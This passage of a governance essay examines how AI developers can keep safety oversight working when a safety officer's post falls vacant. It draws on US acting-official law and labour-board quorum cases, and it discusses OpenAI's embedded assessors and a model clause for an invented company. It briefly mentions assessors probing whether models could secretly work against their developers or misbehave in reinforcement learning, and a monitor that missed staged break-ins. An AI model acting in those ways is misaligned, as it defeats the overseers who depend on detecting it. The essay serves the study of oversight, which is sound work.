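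Courts have recently been stricter. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's top federal prosecutor in L.A. could face new challenge* (2026) describes a unanimous appeals court ruling on Nevada's top federal prosecutor, who was running the office as "first assistant" with nobody above her. The court held that the attorney general could not create an acting US attorney by delegating all the post's duties to someone.

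This may not last, because the Department of Justice has asked the Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, to decide whether a first assistant appointed after the vacancy began can serve as the acting official, and whether someone else can be given all the duties that are not exclusive to the office.

The second question matters for AI companies because the Act restricts only duties that a statute or regulation reserves for one officer. Anthropic's RSO approves "relevant" decisions. If nobody has written down which decisions those are, a manager could take over most of them without claiming to be the RSO. A short list of decisions reserved for the RSO or her deputy would prevent this.

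### No approval while the post is empty

Under the U.S. Code, if someone unlawfully performs a duty reserved for a vacant office, the action has "no force or effect", and nobody may ratify it later. Agencies must also immediately report a vacancy and the name of any acting official to Congress and its auditor.

The ban on ratification is useful for an AI developer. Without it, a company could release a model in June while the post was empty and ask the new officer to approve it in September. By then, the officer would be in her first week and thousands of customers might depend on the model.

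The drawback is that undoing a decision can be very disruptive. Law & Crime reports that a federal judge voided everything Kari Lake did as acting chief executive of the US Agency for Global Media between 31 July and 19 November 2025, including mass layoffs. The ruling helped the employees but left the agency to deal with almost four months of invalid decisions.

Voiding an AI model's release may also come too late. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have copied them. The rule would work better if the release system blocked any model without the officer's digital signature. Engineers could still bypass the block, but they would have to do it deliberately and would leave a record.

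A standstill could delay an urgent safety fix. Having a deputy mostly solves this problem, because the role is then rarely left completely vacant. When it is, the board could approve a fix after an outside reviewer confirms that it adds no new capability.

### Staggered terms and quorums

Committees need protection from losing several members at once. The US National Labor Relations Board has five seats with five-year terms, and one term ends each year. If everyone serves a full term, a new president needs at least two years to replace a majority. An AI company could give its safety committee members three-year terms and replace a third of them each year, so that experienced members could always explain past rulings to new ones.

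Staggered terms don't prevent early departures, and the labour board shrank to two members at the start of 2008. Its members had expected this and delegated their powers to a group of three, with two as a quorum. When the third member's term ended, the remaining two went on to decide nearly 600 cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that they had lacked the authority to do so, because the law required the group to keep at least three members.

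The board's workaround let it keep deciding cases but left many of its decisions open to challenge. A stricter quorum would have stopped that work for more than two years. A temporary stop is easier to defend for a committee that approves AI models, provided that someone outside the committee has a duty to fill empty seats quickly.

OpenAI could adopt a quorum and fixed terms for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but a quorum would be nearly useless while management can decide without the group. OpenAI would first have to make some decisions depend on SAG's vote. Fixed terms make it harder to remove a member who never reads the evidence, so the rules should allow removal for neglect.

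### Internal auditors and outside reviewers

Some checks, such as internal audit, can continue even if the safety officer, her deputy and half the committee leave. Jonas Schuett argued that frontier AI developers need internal auditors, who could find practices that had stopped working, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and take reports from whistleblowers.

An auditor would be well placed to notice a vacancy that managers preferred to ignore. She could report that the company had released four models since March and that no safety officer had reviewed the last two. But she is still an employee, so the company would need to protect her job too. It would also need to find auditors who understand machine learning, or pay to train them.

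Outside reviewers do not depend on the company for promotion. AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 under former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports AVERI's argument that credible audits need deep and secure access to information the company does not publish.

A reviewer's freedom to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic promises that reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about the company's conduct during the review. Reviewers must also say whether any redactions are material to their disagreements with the report. OpenAI set tighter terms for METR's June 2026 evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR (2026) disclosed that its post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

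### What OpenAI's embedded assessors can see

Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under a White House accord on AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

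Mowshowitz set out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Not stated | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
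| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors still have substantial access, which can include unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records, depending on the project. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

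Access to people is much more limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

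Suppose a tester at OpenAI believes that a release skipped its SAG review because the person who normally schedules those reviews has left. An assessor who could read Slack might come across her complaint. Under the current terms, the tester would have to approach an assessor herself, and her managers might find out before she had explained the problem.

Such a complaint would also fall outside the four projects. Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors may find that a model is deceptive or a test is poor, but nobody has asked them to check whether a safety post is vacant or its duties have lapsed.

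Outside assessors also have limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than people. Apollo's four months are a great improvement on six days, but Apollo will not be there to examine any vacancy that begins after it leaves.

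Outside assessors can also depend on particular employees. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a new contact would have to learn what the evaluators needed and might be more nervous about providing it. An agreement that names a replacement contact and lists the records assessors can open themselves would reduce this dependence.

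The assessments are worth having. Mowshowitz welcomes them as a first step but considers them well short of what Altman promised. They could give a safety officer's successor evidence prepared by someone other than the company's managers. They can't replace the successor, because none of the assessors has the power to stop a release.

### A model clause and a sudden resignation

An invented developer, Fernhill AI, has a board, a few independent trustees and an outside reviewer. It could combine most of these rules in about 150 words:

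> The board appoints the Safety Officer and a Deputy. Only the board may remove them or cut their budget, and it must give the outside reviewer written reasons. Neither the Officer nor the Deputy may set research or product goals. Fernhill may not release a model without the Officer's signature. If the Officer leaves or cannot act, the current Deputy takes over all the Officer's powers for up to 120 days. After that, the trustees choose the next Officer. If nobody holds these powers, Fernhill may not release anything. It must withdraw any release that breaks this rule, and no later Officer may approve it retrospectively. Anyone on duty may pause or withdraw a model. The Officer keeps a log of rulings, reasons and open concerns, which the Deputy and the outside reviewer can read. Fernhill announces every vacancy within five business days. The board may not amend this clause while the Officer's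 post is empty.

Suppose the Officer resigns two weeks before Fernhill plans to release a new model. The Deputy takes over the same day. In the log she finds an open concern: the system that monitors the model during long tasks missed six of 40 staged break-ins. Engineers need three weeks to fix it and one week to retest it. She refuses to sign until they finish, so the release slips by two weeks.

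At $20 million a week, Fernhill's delay costs $40 million. The vacancy cost $200 million in the earlier example, where the company could approve nothing until it found a new officer. Fernhill's delay is also better justified, because it comes from a flaw in the model and would probably have happened even if the Officer had stayed.

Fernhill announces the vacancy by the following Monday, a week before the planned release. The outside reviewer can read about the six missed break-ins and ask what the company is doing about them. The reviewer can't stop the release, but the chief executive now knows that someone outside the company will notice if the problem disappears from the log.

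The chief executive could end the Deputy's powers by asking the board to appoint a permanent Officer immediately. If persuading the directors would be as bad for him as a three-week delay, and a candidate they accepted would be 50% likely to sign, then by the earlier formula he would gain only if the Deputy demanded a delay of more than six weeks (3 / 0.5). She wants a two-week delay, so he does not ask for an immediate appointment. Without the clause, an acting officer in the earlier example could demand a delay of only about nine days.

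He might instead call the model a "preview" and give it to 50 customers. This could work because the clause doesn't define "release". Fernhill should add a definition that covers any use by outsiders, and probably high-risk use by its own staff.

If the Deputy had resigned with the Officer, Fernhill could release nothing until the board appointed a new Officer. The directors would be under pressure to do so within days. The new Officer would inherit the log but not the months of conversations behind it, though the reviewer could still compare the new rulings with the old ones.

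The clause is weakest where it relies on the board, because the directors could appoint a new Officer on Tuesday who signs on Wednesday. Fernhill could require a new Officer to wait 30 days before overturning a refusal, unless the outside reviewer agrees that the concern has been resolved. Without this waiting period, the model could still ship on time with the monitoring flaw if the directors would accept anyone the chief executive suggested.
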